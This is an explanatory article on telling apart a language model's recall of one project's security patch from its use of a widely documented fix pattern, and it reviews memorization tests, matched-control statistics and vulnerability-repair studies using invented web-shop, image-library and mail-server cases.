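# Recalling a specific vulnerability fix versus applying a widely documented fix pattern

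## What it means to recall one project's fix

When a program's maintainers repair a security flaw, they publish the code change, called the developer patch. Other projects often copy the patch into their own versions of the program, and security advisories often quote it. Language models train on code and text from such places. A model recalls a fix when it produces the fix because that project's own patch, or a close copy, was in its training data. A model can also produce the same lines by applying a fix pattern, a remedy that tutorials and advisories document for a whole class of flaws.

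The difficult word in this definition is "because". Anyone can lay a model's patch beside the developer's and measure how alike they are. Whether the likeness comes from the training data is a claim about cause, and it turns on what the model would have written had it never seen the patch. Researchers who study memorization have definitions for both halves of the problem. They developed most of them on prose, and the definitions fit patches unevenly, as three invented cases show:

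- A web shop pastes a customer's search term straight into a database query, so an attacker can smuggle in commands (SQL injection). The developer patch passes the term as a separate parameter.
- An image library copies a row of pixels into a fixed block of memory without checking the row's length. The developer patch adds one comparison and an error return.
- A mail server frees a session record while a timer still points to it, and crashes later in unrelated code. The developer patch runs to forty lines: it cancels the timer in a different file, adds a flag to the session record and replaces a helper function.

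### Three grades of likeness

Verbatim recall reproduces the developer patch token for token (tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes). Near-verbatim recall tolerates small differences, such as a renamed variable or a missing comment, and researchers have to choose how small. *Extractable Memorization from First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) allows up to five token edits in a fifty-token passage in one of its experiments. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (Meeus, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2026) uses BLEU, a score for shared runs of one to four tokens, and sets the threshold at 0.75. Functional recall carries over the logic of the patch in different text. Software engineers who look for copied code have long used a similar scale, from copies that differ only in spacing and comments to code that does the same job with different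 syntax.

For a patch, the comparison must cover only the lines that change, because a repair prompt normally contains the vulnerable code and the repaired file repeats nearly all of it. Cooper and colleagues asked OLMo 2 32B Instruct, an open model, to repeat passages word for word: 3,000 that were in its training data and 3,000 from later Wikipedia entries that were not. It succeeded on 70.1% of the seen passages and 70.6% of the unseen ones because it was copying from the prompt. A similarity score over a whole repaired file has the same problem, since hundreds of untouched lines will match the developer's version however the model rewrites the two that needed fixing.

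### Extractable memorization

In the standard test for memorization, an auditor gives the model the first *k* tokens of a text from its training data and checks whether the model continues with the next *ℓ* tokens exactly. If it does, the text is (*k*, *ℓ*)-extractable. Some researchers call this "discoverable" memorization and reserve "extractable" for text that at least one prompt, of any kind, can elicit. To test a patch, the auditor would supply the source file up to where the change begins and check whether the model reproduces the developer's lines.

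In *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024) define memorization as the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well the same model would have predicted it without that training. They point out that the extraction test measures only the trained model and assumes that it would never have produced the text otherwise. This assumption is reasonable for a long, intricate passage but may be false for a short or simple one, in which case the result mixes memorization with how easy the text was to predict anyway. The assumption fails for the image library's patch. A great many C programs compare a length with a limit before copying, so a model that never saw this library could well write the same line.

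Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, give the starker example of a model asked to count from 1 to 1,000. It will probably produce the sequence perfectly, even if it never trained on that exact text. To study the problem under controlled conditions, they trained models on artificial languages whose grammars they had written, so they knew how predictable each language was. They applied the same cutoff for "memorized" to every language. At the point where the model had learned each language best, there was no memorization by that cutoff in an unpredictable language and nearly total memorization in a predictable one. Within a language, the most frequent strings crossed the cutoff first.

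This is a problem for using plain extraction on security fixes. Passing user input as a query parameter is among the most frequently repeated advice in web programming. The extraction test would flag the web shop's patch early, although a model could easily write that patch without recalling the shop's commit.

### Counterfactual memorization

The missing half of the comparison comes from Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*. For a document *x*, they define

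mem(*x*) = (average performance on *x* of models that trained with *x*) − (average performance on *x* of models that trained without *x*)

where performance is the share of tokens in *x* that a model predicts correctly from the tokens before them. To estimate it, they trained 400 small models per collection of text, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. Every document was therefore present for roughly a hundred models and absent for roughly three hundred.

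The scores are higher for distinctive texts than for formulaic ones. A news report about one suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. Automated notices about new stock options, which differ in little more than the company, date and price, scored about 0.04, because models that hadn't been trained on one notice could predict it from the many similar ones. The web shop's patch resembles these notices, since removing it from the training data would still leave thousands of other parameterized queries. The mail server's patch is more like the news report, because hardly anything else in the data would lead a model to predict that flag and that helper function.

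Among documents with near-duplicates, Zhang and colleagues found that scores fell as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39). This happened because models trained without a document had often trained on a near-duplicate of it. Copies of a developer patch appear quickly, both in forks (separate projects that began as copies of the program) and in backports to older releases. If only the original commit of the mail server's patch is removed from the training data, the copies remain, so the score could drop towards zero even for a patch that the model can reproduce word for word.

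The sensible remedy is to withhold the whole family of copies at once. Cooper and colleagues' definition of membership supports this, because it counts a sequence as part of the training data if anything within a chosen tolerance of it is there. How broadly to define the family is still a matter of judgment. If it includes every program that passes a query parameter, the experiment removes the fix pattern along with the patch, and a drop in performance can't show whether the model had recalled one project's fix.

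The other obstacle is cost, since nobody retrains a frontier model hundreds of times to learn about one patch. Lesci and colleagues add that averaging over many training runs describes a type of model, while the practical question usually concerns one particular model. They instead use checkpoints, the saved states of a single model during training. They measure how much the model's predictions improve on a batch of text from just before it trains on that batch to some later point, then subtract the improvement over the same period on text it never trains on. In the Pythia family of open models, larger models memorized more and retained it longer, and text from the end of the first pass through the data left the strongest trace. The method could show how strongly a model retains patches it trained on late, but it yields only averages for whole batches, so it could not settle the case of the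 mail server.

Ghosh and colleagues propose a stricter standard, contextual memorization. If an English speaker and a German speaker both learn a German paragraph by heart, the German speaker relies less on rote because they could have guessed much of it. Similarly, a text counts as memorized only once the model predicts it better than it ever would, at any stage of training, from the rest of the data alone. Contextual memorization never starts earlier than counterfactual memorization. It also shrinks as training data grows, because a model that has learned more of the language can predict more of the text unaided. This is awkward for patches, because the better a model gets at secure programming, the more of the image library's fix it would have written anyway. The same output from the same prompt could therefore count as recall in a weak model and as competence in a strong one. I think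 that is the right result, though it means that whether a patch is recalled always depends on the model as well as the patch.

### Matched controls and the conformal test

Where retraining is out of reach, an auditor can still measure how a model treats comparable text that it cannot have seen. Cooper and colleagues turn this idea into a statistical test, which starts from the generation probability of a text. A model writes one token at a time and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability that it produces a whole continuation *y* after a prompt *p* is the product of the steps:

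P(*y* | *p*) = P(*y*₁ | *p*) × P(*y*₂ | *p*, *y*₁) × … × P(*y*ₗ | *p*, *y*₁, …, *y*ₗ₋₁)

The probability of a continuation falls quickly as it gets longer. If every token has a probability of 0.9, a ten-token continuation has a probability of about 0.35 and a fifty-token one about 0.005.

Next the auditor collects *N* matched controls. These come from the same kind of source as the text under suspicion and have the same format and length, but they are known to be absent from the training data. The auditor scores the controls and the suspect text *s* in the same way and computes the conformal p-value:

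p(*s*) = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as *s*) / (*N* + 1)

If the model had never seen *s* either, the score for *s* would be equally likely to land at any rank among the control scores and would rarely rank very high. The auditor fixes an acceptable false-alarm rate beforehand and claims memorization only when the p-value is no larger than that rate. With 5,000 controls and a rate of 0.1%, the suspect text has to beat the fifth-highest control. A text that falls short may still be memorized in a form that this prompt does not bring out.

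Cooper and colleagues ran the comparison on OLMo 2 32B, whose training data is public. They took 5,000 Wikipedia passages from entries in the training data, dated January 2021 to December 2023, and 5,000 from 2024 entries that were not in it. For each passage, they gave the model fifty tokens and had it continue with the most probable token at each step.

| Length of ending | Reproduced, seen passages | Baseline from unseen passages |
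|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% |

At ten tokens, the model reproduced unseen endings about 24% as often as seen ones. An auditor who looked only at the seen passages would have attributed their whole 7.54% reproduction rate to memorization. At fifty tokens, the rate for unseen endings was almost zero, and the one passage behind it turned out to have a copy in the training data. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, a ten-token ending needs a generation probability above 0.95 to count as memorized, while a fifty-token ending needs only about 1 in 110,000.

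Many security fixes, such as the image library's check (something like `if (len > max) return -1;`), are only about as long as the ten-token endings. The 1.84% rate for Wikipedia does not carry over to code, and the rate for routine checks may well be higher because such code is more regular than encyclopedia prose. If a model writes the image library's patch with near certainty but is equally certain about similar checks in programs it has never seen, its certainty is not evidence of recall. The mail server's forty lines come to several hundred tokens, and an exact match there would be very hard to explain except by recall. The same comparison can be made for patches, using fixes published after the model's training data ends as controls.

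The result depends on the quality of the controls. Controls that are harder to predict than the suspect text set the threshold too low, which leads to false claims of memorization. If the training data contains hidden copies of the controls, the threshold is too high and real memorization is missed.

Cooper and colleagues also distinguish what a model has memorized from what it is likely to output. They compared *The Da Vinci Code* with a later book by the same author, using the model Llama 3.1 70B. By this measure, the model had memorized 68.5% of the novel, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. They reserve the term "extractable memorization" for text that passes the matched comparison and that the model would almost certainly generate within a realistic number of tries. A repair test usually allows a handful of tries, so verbatim recall can raise a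 score only for patches the model is likely to reproduce within that many.

### The same logic in different text

Text comparison misses a model that rewrites what it has learned. Meeus and colleagues call a training function functionally memorized when three conditions hold:

1. The model's version behaves like the original when both run on the same inputs.
2. The two texts overlap little.
3. A reference model, as similar as possible but without exposure to the function, does not produce an equivalent version.

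For the third condition, they used pairs of checkpoints from four open models: OLMo-3 in two sizes, StarCoder and CrystalCoder. The reference was a model before a late stage of training, and the target was the same model after it had trained on the code in question. They drew functions of 10 to 50 lines in Python, Java, C, Rust and Go from the late-stage code, and had another model select those with logic that an owner might want to protect, such as hard-coded business rules. That left up to 5,000 functions per dataset. The target and reference each received a function's signature and some preceding code, and wrote the rest of the function.

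To compare behaviour, a coding agent built a working environment for each function and ran the original and the generated versions on about ten varied inputs. It recorded return values, errors, calls to other components and changes to files. Two versions counted as equivalent if their records matched on at least 80% of the inputs. The agent reached a conclusive result for about 90% of the functions.

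Between 0.3% and 3.4% of the selected functions met all three conditions, with the highest rates in the largest model, OLMo-3-32B. Text similarity missed 92.2% of the functions that the execution test flagged for that model. One of the flagged functions had hard-coded values for particular cities in its original version. The target model wrote a differently structured function that matched the original's behaviour on 80% of the inputs, while the reference model's version matched on none.

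The city values are persuasive evidence of recall, because nothing in a function signature would lead a programmer to them. The overall rate is a less secure measure. The target had trained on much more than the selected functions, and some of its advantage may come from being better at programming, as Meeus and colleagues acknowledge. They also counted how many relatives each Python function had in the training data. Functions that the model reproduced in behaviour but not in text had on average 83 relatives with similar meaning and different wording, and fewer than one close textual copy. Functions that it did not reproduce had 14 such relatives. Many differently worded versions of the same logic come very close to being a fix pattern. If the 83 relatives stayed in the training data, withholding one project's version might change nothing, and the case would then not count as recall under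 a strict reading of "because that project's patch was there".

The first condition is also hard to apply to patches. Any correct repair of the image library rejects overlong rows and leaves other images alone, so it behaves like the developer patch on almost every input, and the same is true of the web shop. Even for the mail server, a repair that keeps the session record alive until the timer has fired could pass the same checks as one that cancels the timer. Since good patches should behave equivalently, identifying recall depends almost entirely on the reference model. The execution record helps mainly when it captures incidental choices, such as an unusual error code that the developers happened to pick.

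### Exposure without recall

Checking whether the developer patch was in the training data does not replace these comparisons. In *Model See, Model Do?*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026) tested how much such exposure explains. They took 16,899 pairs of buggy and corrected code from Java projects, each pair differing in a single statement, and searched for both versions in The Stack v2, a large public code collection used to train the models in their study. They found neither version for 67% of the pairs, both for 13%, only the bug for 7% and only the fix for 14%.

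They then gave the models the code that precedes the statement and collected five completions per pair. In every exposure group, the completions matched the buggy line more often than the corrected one. Exposure to the bug alone markedly raised the rate of buggy completions. Exposure to the fix alone raised the rate of correct completions only slightly in the StarCoder2 models and hardly or not at all in SmolLM3.

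The probabilities that the models assigned to the two versions give a different result, which depends on the metric. When versions were compared by their least probable token, the fix scored higher in 68–72% of pairs where only the fix was in the training data, and in 77–79% where only the bug was. This preference can hardly be recall of the fix, since it was more common when the fix was absent. When versions were compared by average token probability, StarCoder2-7B scored the fix higher in 60% of the fix-only pairs and 38% of the bug-only pairs, which does look like an effect of exposure to the training data.

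These were ordinary Java bugs, almost all under 64 tokens long, and the models were completing code with no hint that anything needed repair. A prompt that names a vulnerability might elicit a stored fix that plain completion does not. The groups also differ in more than exposure. Bugs in the bug-only group had survived for 14,152 commits on average, against 6,169 across the whole set, so they may be mistakes that look especially natural. Only exact matches counted, so the test would miss a fix recalled in altered form.

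Even so, a model won't necessarily reproduce a patch that was in its training data. The flawed version is often there too. Al-Kaswan and colleagues cite earlier work which found that 17% of the files in The Stack v2 had newer versions, and that around 17% of those newer versions were bug fixes. Such a collection may contain more copies of the image library's code without the check than with it.

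## What a fix pattern contains and what it leaves open

A fix pattern has slots, which are parts left open because they depend on the program under repair. One fix pattern for the image library's flaw is "Before copying, compare the length with the size of the destination, and stop if it is too long." To turn it into a patch, a model has to work out details that no tutorial contains: which variable holds the length, how large the destination is and what the function should do when the check fails.

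A model that applies a fix pattern has to fill the pattern's slots from the code in front of it, whereas in a recalled patch the maintainers have already filled them. The table places the three invented cases on a scale from one project's patch to general security knowledge.

| Level | Web shop | Image library | Mail server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact diff | The published query with its parameter | `if (len > max) return -1;` | The forty published lines |
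| Same edit, other names | The same query, with the search term renamed | `if (n > limit) return -1;` | The same forty lines, with the flag and helper renamed |
| Template with slots | Put a placeholder in [query] and pass [value] separately | Before [copy]: if [length] > [limit], then [response] | Before freeing [object], cancel [every pending use of it] |
| Strategy for the weakness class | Use parameterized queries | Check lengths before copying | Make sure nothing still needs an object before freeing it |
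| Security principle | Input must never act as a command | Every write stays inside its buffer | No code uses memory after its release |

Functional recall (the same logic in different text) belongs with the top two rows because the recalled fix already fills the template's slots. From the third row down, the model has to fill them itself. For the web shop, the template is almost a finished patch. For the mail server, the slot "every pending use of it" leaves most of the original problem unsolved, and nothing in the template indicates a need for the maintainers' flag or helper function.

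### Filling the slots

The most obvious slot is the limit. *VulKey* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 416 repairs of two common flaws, out-of-bounds writes (as in the image library) and use-after-free (as in the mail server). About half of the out-of-bounds repairs inserted a range check, but the checks had little else in common. One compared a value with a calculated length, another with the height of an image, and another with a protocol's minimum of 22 bytes.

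The check needs the right units as well as the right number. Suppose the image library measures rows in pixels and its memory block in bytes, with four bytes to a pixel. A check that compares the two numbers directly looks right but accepts rows up to four times the size of the block.

Even the choice of template can depend on which inputs the program is supposed to accept. *Not Just Any Example* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compares three repairs of code that could read or write outside a table. A Linux networking component now rejects the out-of-range request. The security library tpm2-tss enlarges its table from 255 to 256 entries, because the request that overran it was legitimate. A Linux watchdog driver changes `>` to `>=` so that its search finds the entry for the longest permitted timeout. The same edit in the remote-desktop program FreeRDP makes it reject an index just past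 the end of a list. A model that had learned only to change `>` to `>=` would therefore have no basis for predicting whether the edit accepts an input or rejects one.

A fix pattern also leaves open where the change goes. The program often crashes far from the faulty logic, especially with use-after-free bugs. In *Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair*, Wang, Basque and colleagues (2026) present a repair agent (a language model that can read a repository, run commands and test its own patches). The agent ranks functions by how likely they are to need the fix. For use-after-free, it gives the most weight to functions involved in freeing the memory, ahead of those on the path to the crash. *PatchBench* (2026) documents that agents without such guidance often add a familiar check at the crash site and leave the cause in place.

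The patch also has to do something when a check fails. It can return an error, skip the item, shorten the input or stop the program, but the rest of the code may handle only one of these correctly. Silent shortening is easy to miss in testing because the program keeps running with damaged data.

For memory that a program allocates and frees, the hardest detail to fill in when applying a fix pattern is ownership, meaning which part of the code must release an object and which parts still need it. *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?* (2026) gives an example from jansson, a C library, where the code frees a string called `key` and then uses it in an error message. A standard remedy for such flaws is reference counting, which tracks how many parts of a program still need an object. GPT-4o chose this remedy but applied it to the wrong object. It lowered the count of a different variable,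 which had no count at that point, and the code still used `key` after freeing it.

One experiment comes close to measuring how hard slots are by fixing everything else. Zheng, Galanopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *CodeMechanic*, reduced the bounds check to a template with three slots: the pointer the program is about to use, the start of the buffer and its end. The guard always goes immediately before the dangerous access and always stops the program if

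pointer < start, or pointer + size of the item > end

The guard includes the item's size because a pointer can lie inside a buffer while the eight-byte value it points to runs past the end. The team meant the guard as a stopgap until developers repair the root cause, the faulty logic that makes the flaw possible.

They tried it on 101 real memory errors with Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, and gave it a debugger and tools for searching the code. The system identified the pointer in 78 cases but failed to find the buffer's range in about 42% of those, mainly because programs tend to define buffers far from where they use them. It filled all three slots for 45 errors, and for 37 of these it wrote a guard that stopped the proof of concept, the input known to trigger the flaw. Most failures therefore happened before the system could write a check, because it could not fill all three slots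 for more than half of the errors.

Some guards stopped the proof of concept even though the model had filled a slot incorrectly. In one, the model set the end of the buffer at the position the program had just reached, so the guard would also stop valid runs. In another, it copied an absolute memory address from the debugger, which would be meaningless the next time the program ran.

### Extracting patterns from past fixes

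Researchers identify fix patterns by comparing many published patches for recurring changes. Liu and colleagues first labelled the changes in 300 patches by hand, using about twenty kinds of action, most prominently adding, changing or removing a check before an operation. They then analysed 3,816 patches to C and C++ programs from 348 repositories. A neural network trained on code reviews converted each patch into a list of numbers representing how the code changed, and a clustering algorithm sorted the patches into 64 groups.

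The researchers set the number of groups at 64 in advance, so it does not show how many patterns exist. They described the groups' contents using twelve broad categories for a patch's main approach and ten specific patterns drawn from reading the code. The specific patterns include clearing a whole data structure before sending it out, limiting how deeply a decoder may call itself, and checking that a multiplication does not overflow before using the result as a memory size. Language models assigned the broad categories, and a human auditor agreed with them on 79 of 100 patches.

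The patches are unevenly distributed across the categories. "Check and reject", which includes the image library's fix, accounts for 53.9% of them. "Protect object lifetime", which includes the mail server's fix, accounts for 7.9%, and "separate data from instructions", which includes the web shop's fix, accounts for only 0.8%. The last figure reflects the choice of languages, since C programs seldom build database queries.

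To test whether patterns help, Liu and colleagues gave four language models 291 vulnerable pieces of code to repair, none of them used in the clustering. The prompt contained the vulnerable functions but no description of the flaw. In most conditions it also contained three past fixes for other vulnerabilities. Each model had three tries.

| Past fixes in the prompt | Repaired, average of four models |
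|---|---|
| None | 37.9% |
| Three chosen at random | 36.9% |
| Three with similar code changes | 49.2% |
| Three from the categories usual for the violated requirement | 48.5% |
| Three screened for the same repair mechanism | 56.9% |

Random fixes did not help, so the gain comes from the relevance of the examples rather than from seeing more security patches. Selecting examples by violated requirement beat random selection by 11.6 percentage points, and by 8.3 points when examples from the target's own project and related projects were excluded. This is good evidence that a pattern from one project can help a model repair another.

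The size of the effect is less certain. The main experiment searched for similar changes using the developer patch for the flaw under repair, which nobody has for a new vulnerability. When the search used the model's own draft fix instead, the two guided methods reached 41.6% and 43.2%, and even those drafts were written with hints about which lines to change. Another language model, GPT-6 Luna, judged the patches by reading them, without running them. A person reviewed 60 of the accepted patches and found that 55 blocked the dangerous path, but could confirm that legitimate behaviour was also intact in only 38.

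The gains also shrank as repairs became more complicated. Examples with similar code changes added 20.0 points over random ones on easy targets, where the developer patch was a short edit in one place, and 3.8 points on hard ones, which involved several functions or larger edits. Each model wrote a plan before writing code. With these examples, the share of plans that identified the problem rose from 33.4% to 47.0%, while the share that listed every necessary step rose from 21.6% to 31.8%. An example from another project can show what kind of protection is missing, but it contains nothing about the target's callers or conventions, which are needed to fill the slots of a hard repair.

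### VulKey's three levels

Li and colleagues store patterns more compactly. Each pattern has three levels: a weakness class from the public Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a syntactic action such as "insert range checker", and a key element, which is a short piece of code that shows what the action is for. For use-after-free, the action "insert method invocation" with the key element `mutex_lock` means adding a lock so that one thread cannot free an object while another is using it. The same action with the key element `get_net` is a different fix, reference counting.

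The system works in stages:

1. GPT-4.1 reads each of 3,789 past fixes and extracts one action and one key element. The key element must appear word for word in the lines that the patch added (or deleted, if the patch only removes code).
2. A small model, the matcher, learns to predict the action and key element from the weakness class and the vulnerable function.
3. For a new flaw, the matcher proposes its ten most likely patterns.
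4. A larger code model, which has trained on about 97,000 ordinary Java bug fixes and then on the security fixes, writes ten patches for each proposal.

The test set held 435 vulnerabilities in C and C++. A repair counted only if one of the patches matched the developer's patch exactly, apart from spaces and comments. VulKey repaired 31.5% of the vulnerabilities, and the same code model without patterns repaired 23.9% with the same number of patches. This is the fairest comparison because the two systems differ only in the guidance. GPT-5 repaired 10.6%, but it had ten tries instead of a hundred and no training on this kind of task, and exact matching rejects correct patches written differently from the developer's. When human reviewers accepted equivalent patches, the rates were 43.2% for VulKey and 36.5% for the unguided model. On 35 Java vulnerabilities, where each system could write up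 to 1,000 patches, VulKey repaired 18 and the unguided model 14. The team also checked the C and C++ test set for overlap with the code model's training data.

The matcher's errors again show that the form of a fix is easier to predict than its contents. In a sample of 100 cases, its ten proposals included the right action in 80% and the right key element in 58%. Its first proposal had the right action in 43% and the right key element in 19%. Li and colleagues also examined 100 failed repairs. In 35 the model lacked definitions from outside the function, in 24 it lacked knowledge of how to use the project's own functions, and in 10 it missed an exact constant or string. The vulnerable function alone could not supply these details. VulKey had these difficulties even though its input marked the lines to change.

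One result seems to conflict with the retrieval experiment. When Li and colleagues put whole past fixes in the prompt, the code model's score fell from 23.9% to 11.9% with random fixes of the same weakness class, and to 17.9% with fixes of similar-looking code. They attribute the drop to the model's tendency to imitate the names and incidental logic in the examples. However, Liu and colleagues chose examples by how the code changed, while Li and colleagues chose them by how the flawed code looked, and functions that look alike can need different repairs. The two studies also used different models and scoring, so they do not settle whether a whole example or an abstract pattern is the better guide.

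### Repair rates by weakness class

If patterns differ in how much they leave open, repair rates should differ between weakness classes. The clearest evidence comes from *Open-Source Intelligence for Code Provenance and the Security Patterns* (Rashidi, 2026). Rashidi gave seven open-weight models 21 short programs, each with one well-known flaw, and asked for corrected versions. Of 131 repairs, 77% succeeded.

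| Flaw | Successful repairs |
|---|---|
| Predictable random numbers | 12 of 12 |
| Web interface open to every other site | 7 of 7 |
| SQL injection | 27 of 28 |
| Password or key written into the code | 10 of 11 |
| Fetching any address a user supplies | 4 of 5 |
| Command injection | 10 of 13 |
| Login token accepted without a signature check | 5 of 7 |
| User input inserted into a web page as code | 5 of 7 |
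| Passwords stored with the weak hash MD5 | 13 of 21 |
| Unsafe loading of stored objects | 2 of 4 |
| Path traversal (access to files outside a folder) | 6 of 13 |
| Redirect to any address a user supplies | 0 of 3 |

Rashidi concludes that models do best when they can replace an insecure call with one standard library call, as with parameterized queries, and worst when they have to add a check that the original code lacked. The highest and lowest success rates in the table fit this conclusion well, but the middle ones fit it less well. Replacing MD5 is a standard substitution, and Rashidi lists it among the most reliable repairs, but models succeeded at it only 62% of the time.

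The grading may have widened the gap. Rashidi used regular expressions, which search for fixed patterns of text. A repair passed only if one expression confirmed that the insecure code was gone and another confirmed that the expected secure code was present. This works for parameterized queries, which nearly always look alike. But a path check can take many forms, and the grader would reject a correct one that its expressions didn't cover. It could also accept a secure call used wrongly. The low scores for path traversal and redirects may therefore partly reflect how varied the correct fixes are, and several rows are based on very few attempts. In 16% of all repairs, though, the models removed the insecure code and the grader found no proper defence in its place. This would happen, for example, if a model deleted the MD5 call and stored the password as plain text.

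In real projects the rates are much lower. *CVE-Factory* (2026) tested ten models from 2025 as agents on 190 CVEs, which are publicly catalogued vulnerabilities in particular products. The models repaired 38–47% of SQL and command injection flaws, 17.9% of path traversals and 10.8% of code injections, in which an attacker gets the program to run their own code. The ordering resembles Rashidi's, although the repair rate for SQL injection fell from nearly 100% to less than half. The remedy was the same, but unlike in the short programs, the agent first had to find the vulnerable query in a repository, and tests checked both the attack and the program's normal functions.

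*Why LLMs Fail* (2026) found a similar contrast. Models fixed 45% of infinite loop cases, with fairly mechanical edits, but none of the cases of improper input validation. "Improper input validation" is so general a category that it hardly suggests a template for the fix.

Rashidi's test had no memory errors, and studies that do include them disagree about how much harder use-after-free is than a missing bounds check:

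| Study and measure | Out-of-bounds errors | Use-after-free |
|---|---|---|
| VulKey, exact match | 36.1% (writes only) | 20.7% |
| *On the Evaluation of Large Language Models in Multilingual Vulnerability Repair* (2025), exact match, best model in each class | 17.1% (writes only) | 26.7% |
| *AgenticRepair* (2026), success rate of a repair agent | 74.7% | 68.6% |

Each exact-match figure for use-after-free is based on about thirty cases and reflects agreement with the maintainers' wording as well as skill. The agent's results cover 150 out-of-bounds cases and 51 use-after-free cases. The six-point gap between the two classes is small given how much their fix patterns differ in completeness.

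### A nearly complete recipe and a named goal

For SQL injection, the pattern determines almost the whole fix. The developer finds the query, replaces the pasted text with a placeholder and passes the text separately, and the database library handles units, limits and escaping. But if the web shop also lets customers choose which column to sort by, a placeholder will not work, because databases accept parameters for values but not for column names. The developer then needs a list of permitted columns, and can work out what belongs on it only from the shop's own code.

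The literature on use-after-free describes one goal, preventing any use of an object after its release, and several unrelated ways to reach it. In the repairs that Li and colleagues inspected, the most common action accounted for only 27 of 167 cases, and most of those used either locks or reference counts. Liu and colleagues found a similar spread in the wider group of flaws where code uses or releases an object in the wrong state. About 37% of the patches protected the object's lifetime, 21% initialized or cleared data, and 9% coordinated threads. Two Linux patches in the same category make opposite edits. One frees a buffer that three error exits had left allocated, and the other skips a release because an earlier function had already done the cleanup.

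A correct patch therefore shows different things for different classes of vulnerability. For the web shop, it shows that the model recognized the flaw and knew the standard fix. In a large repository, it also shows that the model could find the query. It reveals little about whether the model can reason through an unfamiliar program, because the fix requires little such reasoning.

How much a correct bounds check shows about the model depends on how hard it is to fill in the details the pattern leaves open, such as the limit. If the limit is a named constant on the line above, this takes hardly any work. If the buffer's size is set in another file and in different units, a correct check means that the model either traced the size through the program or had already seen the fix.

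The mail server's patch could be the strongest evidence of ability, since no template would lead a model to the timer in a different file. But recall would also help most here, because the published patch supplies exactly what the pattern leaves out. An agent that can run the program can also try one remedy after another until the crash stops, which may be why *AgenticRepair* found such a small gap. That takes skill, but less knowledge of which code owns the session record than the finished patch suggests.

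## When a patch that matches the developer's shows recall

If a model repairs the mail server with the maintainers' own flag and helper function, it has almost certainly seen their patch. The argument for this conclusion has two premises:

1. The model's patch matches the developer patch.
2. A match would be improbable if the model had not recalled the developer patch.

We can check the first premise just by comparing the two patches. The second is safe to assume for the mail server's forty lines but doubtful for the image library's one-line check.

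### The argument as a hypothesis test

Kong, Cheng and Xie (2025), in *Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, wrote prompts designed to make a model recall its training data and compared the resulting bug fixes with the developers'. Over 78% of the bugs that the models corrected had fixes identical to the developers'.

Two of the three researchers, with another colleague, then turned the argument into a formal hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the model has not memorized the fix. The tester picks an event that would be improbable under this hypothesis, and rejects the hypothesis if the event occurs. The team used two such events:

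1. The model's correct patch is identical to the developer's.
2. The tester alters the buggy code so heavily that a model working from it should no longer produce the original fix, and the model produces it anyway.

They applied the test to Defects4J, a widely used collection of Java bugs that is probably in the training data of most models. They also used GitBug-Java, a newer collection that the models were unlikely to have seen. On Defects4J, two of the models gave these results:

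| Event | GPT-3.5 | CodeLlama-7b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct patches identical to the developer's | 78.83% | 87.42% |
| Bugs still fixed in the original way after heavy alteration | 81.82% | 88.24% |

The percentages do not carry over to current repair agents, because both models are several generations old and the bugs are ordinary programming mistakes rather than security flaws. The framework carries over better, because anyone who uses it must defend the second premise. The team used it to test earlier methods of detecting memorization, and most had an AUROC below 0.5 in this setting. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a memorized item above one that is not memorized, so guessing scores 0.5. The team's explanation was that the events these methods rely on may not be improbable enough under the null hypothesis.

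The same objection applies to the first of their own events. The 78.83% is a share of correct patches, which are more likely than other patches to match the developer's. If the only sensible fix for a bug is a one-line change, nearly every correct patch will be identical to the developer's, whether or not the model recalled it. The second event is better evidence, since a model working only from the altered code would have less reason to produce the original fix. But if the flaw is just as clear in the altered code, the original fix may still be the natural one.

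Replacing exact matches with likelihood scores does not remove the difficulty. In *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair*, De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) used the same two bug collections with newer models. They measured negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model assigns a text high probability. They treat a low value as supporting evidence of leakage, but not as proof by itself. They also date the bugs in GitBug-Java, the supposedly unseen collection, to January–October 2023, so a model trained on later data could have seen all the fixes.

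### Matches that need no recall

In *BenchChecker*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) reject patch matching as a test for contamination (exposure to test material that inflates a model's score) because it can produce both false positives and false negatives. A model can infer a patch close to the developer's from the issue description and other context. It can also memorize the logic of a fix and write it differently, especially when it works as an agent and revises the patch over many steps.

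They test instead whether a whole repository was in the training data. The tester splits pieces of its code into a beginning and an ending, gives the model the beginning, and checks whether any of a large set of responses reproduces the ending exactly. The pieces have to meet three conditions:

- The piece occurs more than once in the repository, which makes memorization more likely.
- The ending is rare in other repositories.
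- The beginning gives little indication of the ending.

Wu and colleagues cite null pointer checks as endings that are too common to be useful. The image library's check and the web shop's parameterized query would also be too common to show recall.

If the model reproduces *k* endings out of *n*, the p-value is the probability of at least that many hits by a model that never saw the repository:

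p = Σ C(*n*, *i*) × *P*₀^*i* × (1 − *P*₀)^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = *k* to *n*

Here *P*₀ is the hit rate for unseen repositories. Suppose a model reproduces 6 of 20 endings. If *P*₀ is 0.1, the p-value is about 0.01, which is good evidence that the repository was in the training data. If *P*₀ is 0.3, the p-value is about 0.58, which is no evidence. The conclusion can therefore depend heavily on the choice of *P*₀. Wu and colleagues recommend measuring it on repositories outside the training data where possible, and otherwise using a small fixed value such as 0.1. Even a significant result doesn't show whether the model used any particular patch from the repository.

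For code, the baseline can account for most of the matches. Meeus and colleagues measured it by comparing model checkpoints from before and after training on a set of functions. After training, OLMo-3-32B reproduced 1.6% of the Python functions in one dataset nearly word for word, but the earlier checkpoint had already reproduced 1.2%. Only 0.5% of the functions were reproduced by the later checkpoint alone. The earlier checkpoint may have seen near-identical code elsewhere, or it may have predicted routine code from context. In either case, counting only the later checkpoint's matches would have overstated the number due to that stage of training about threefold. For Rust functions, the earlier checkpoint's rate reached 4.3%.

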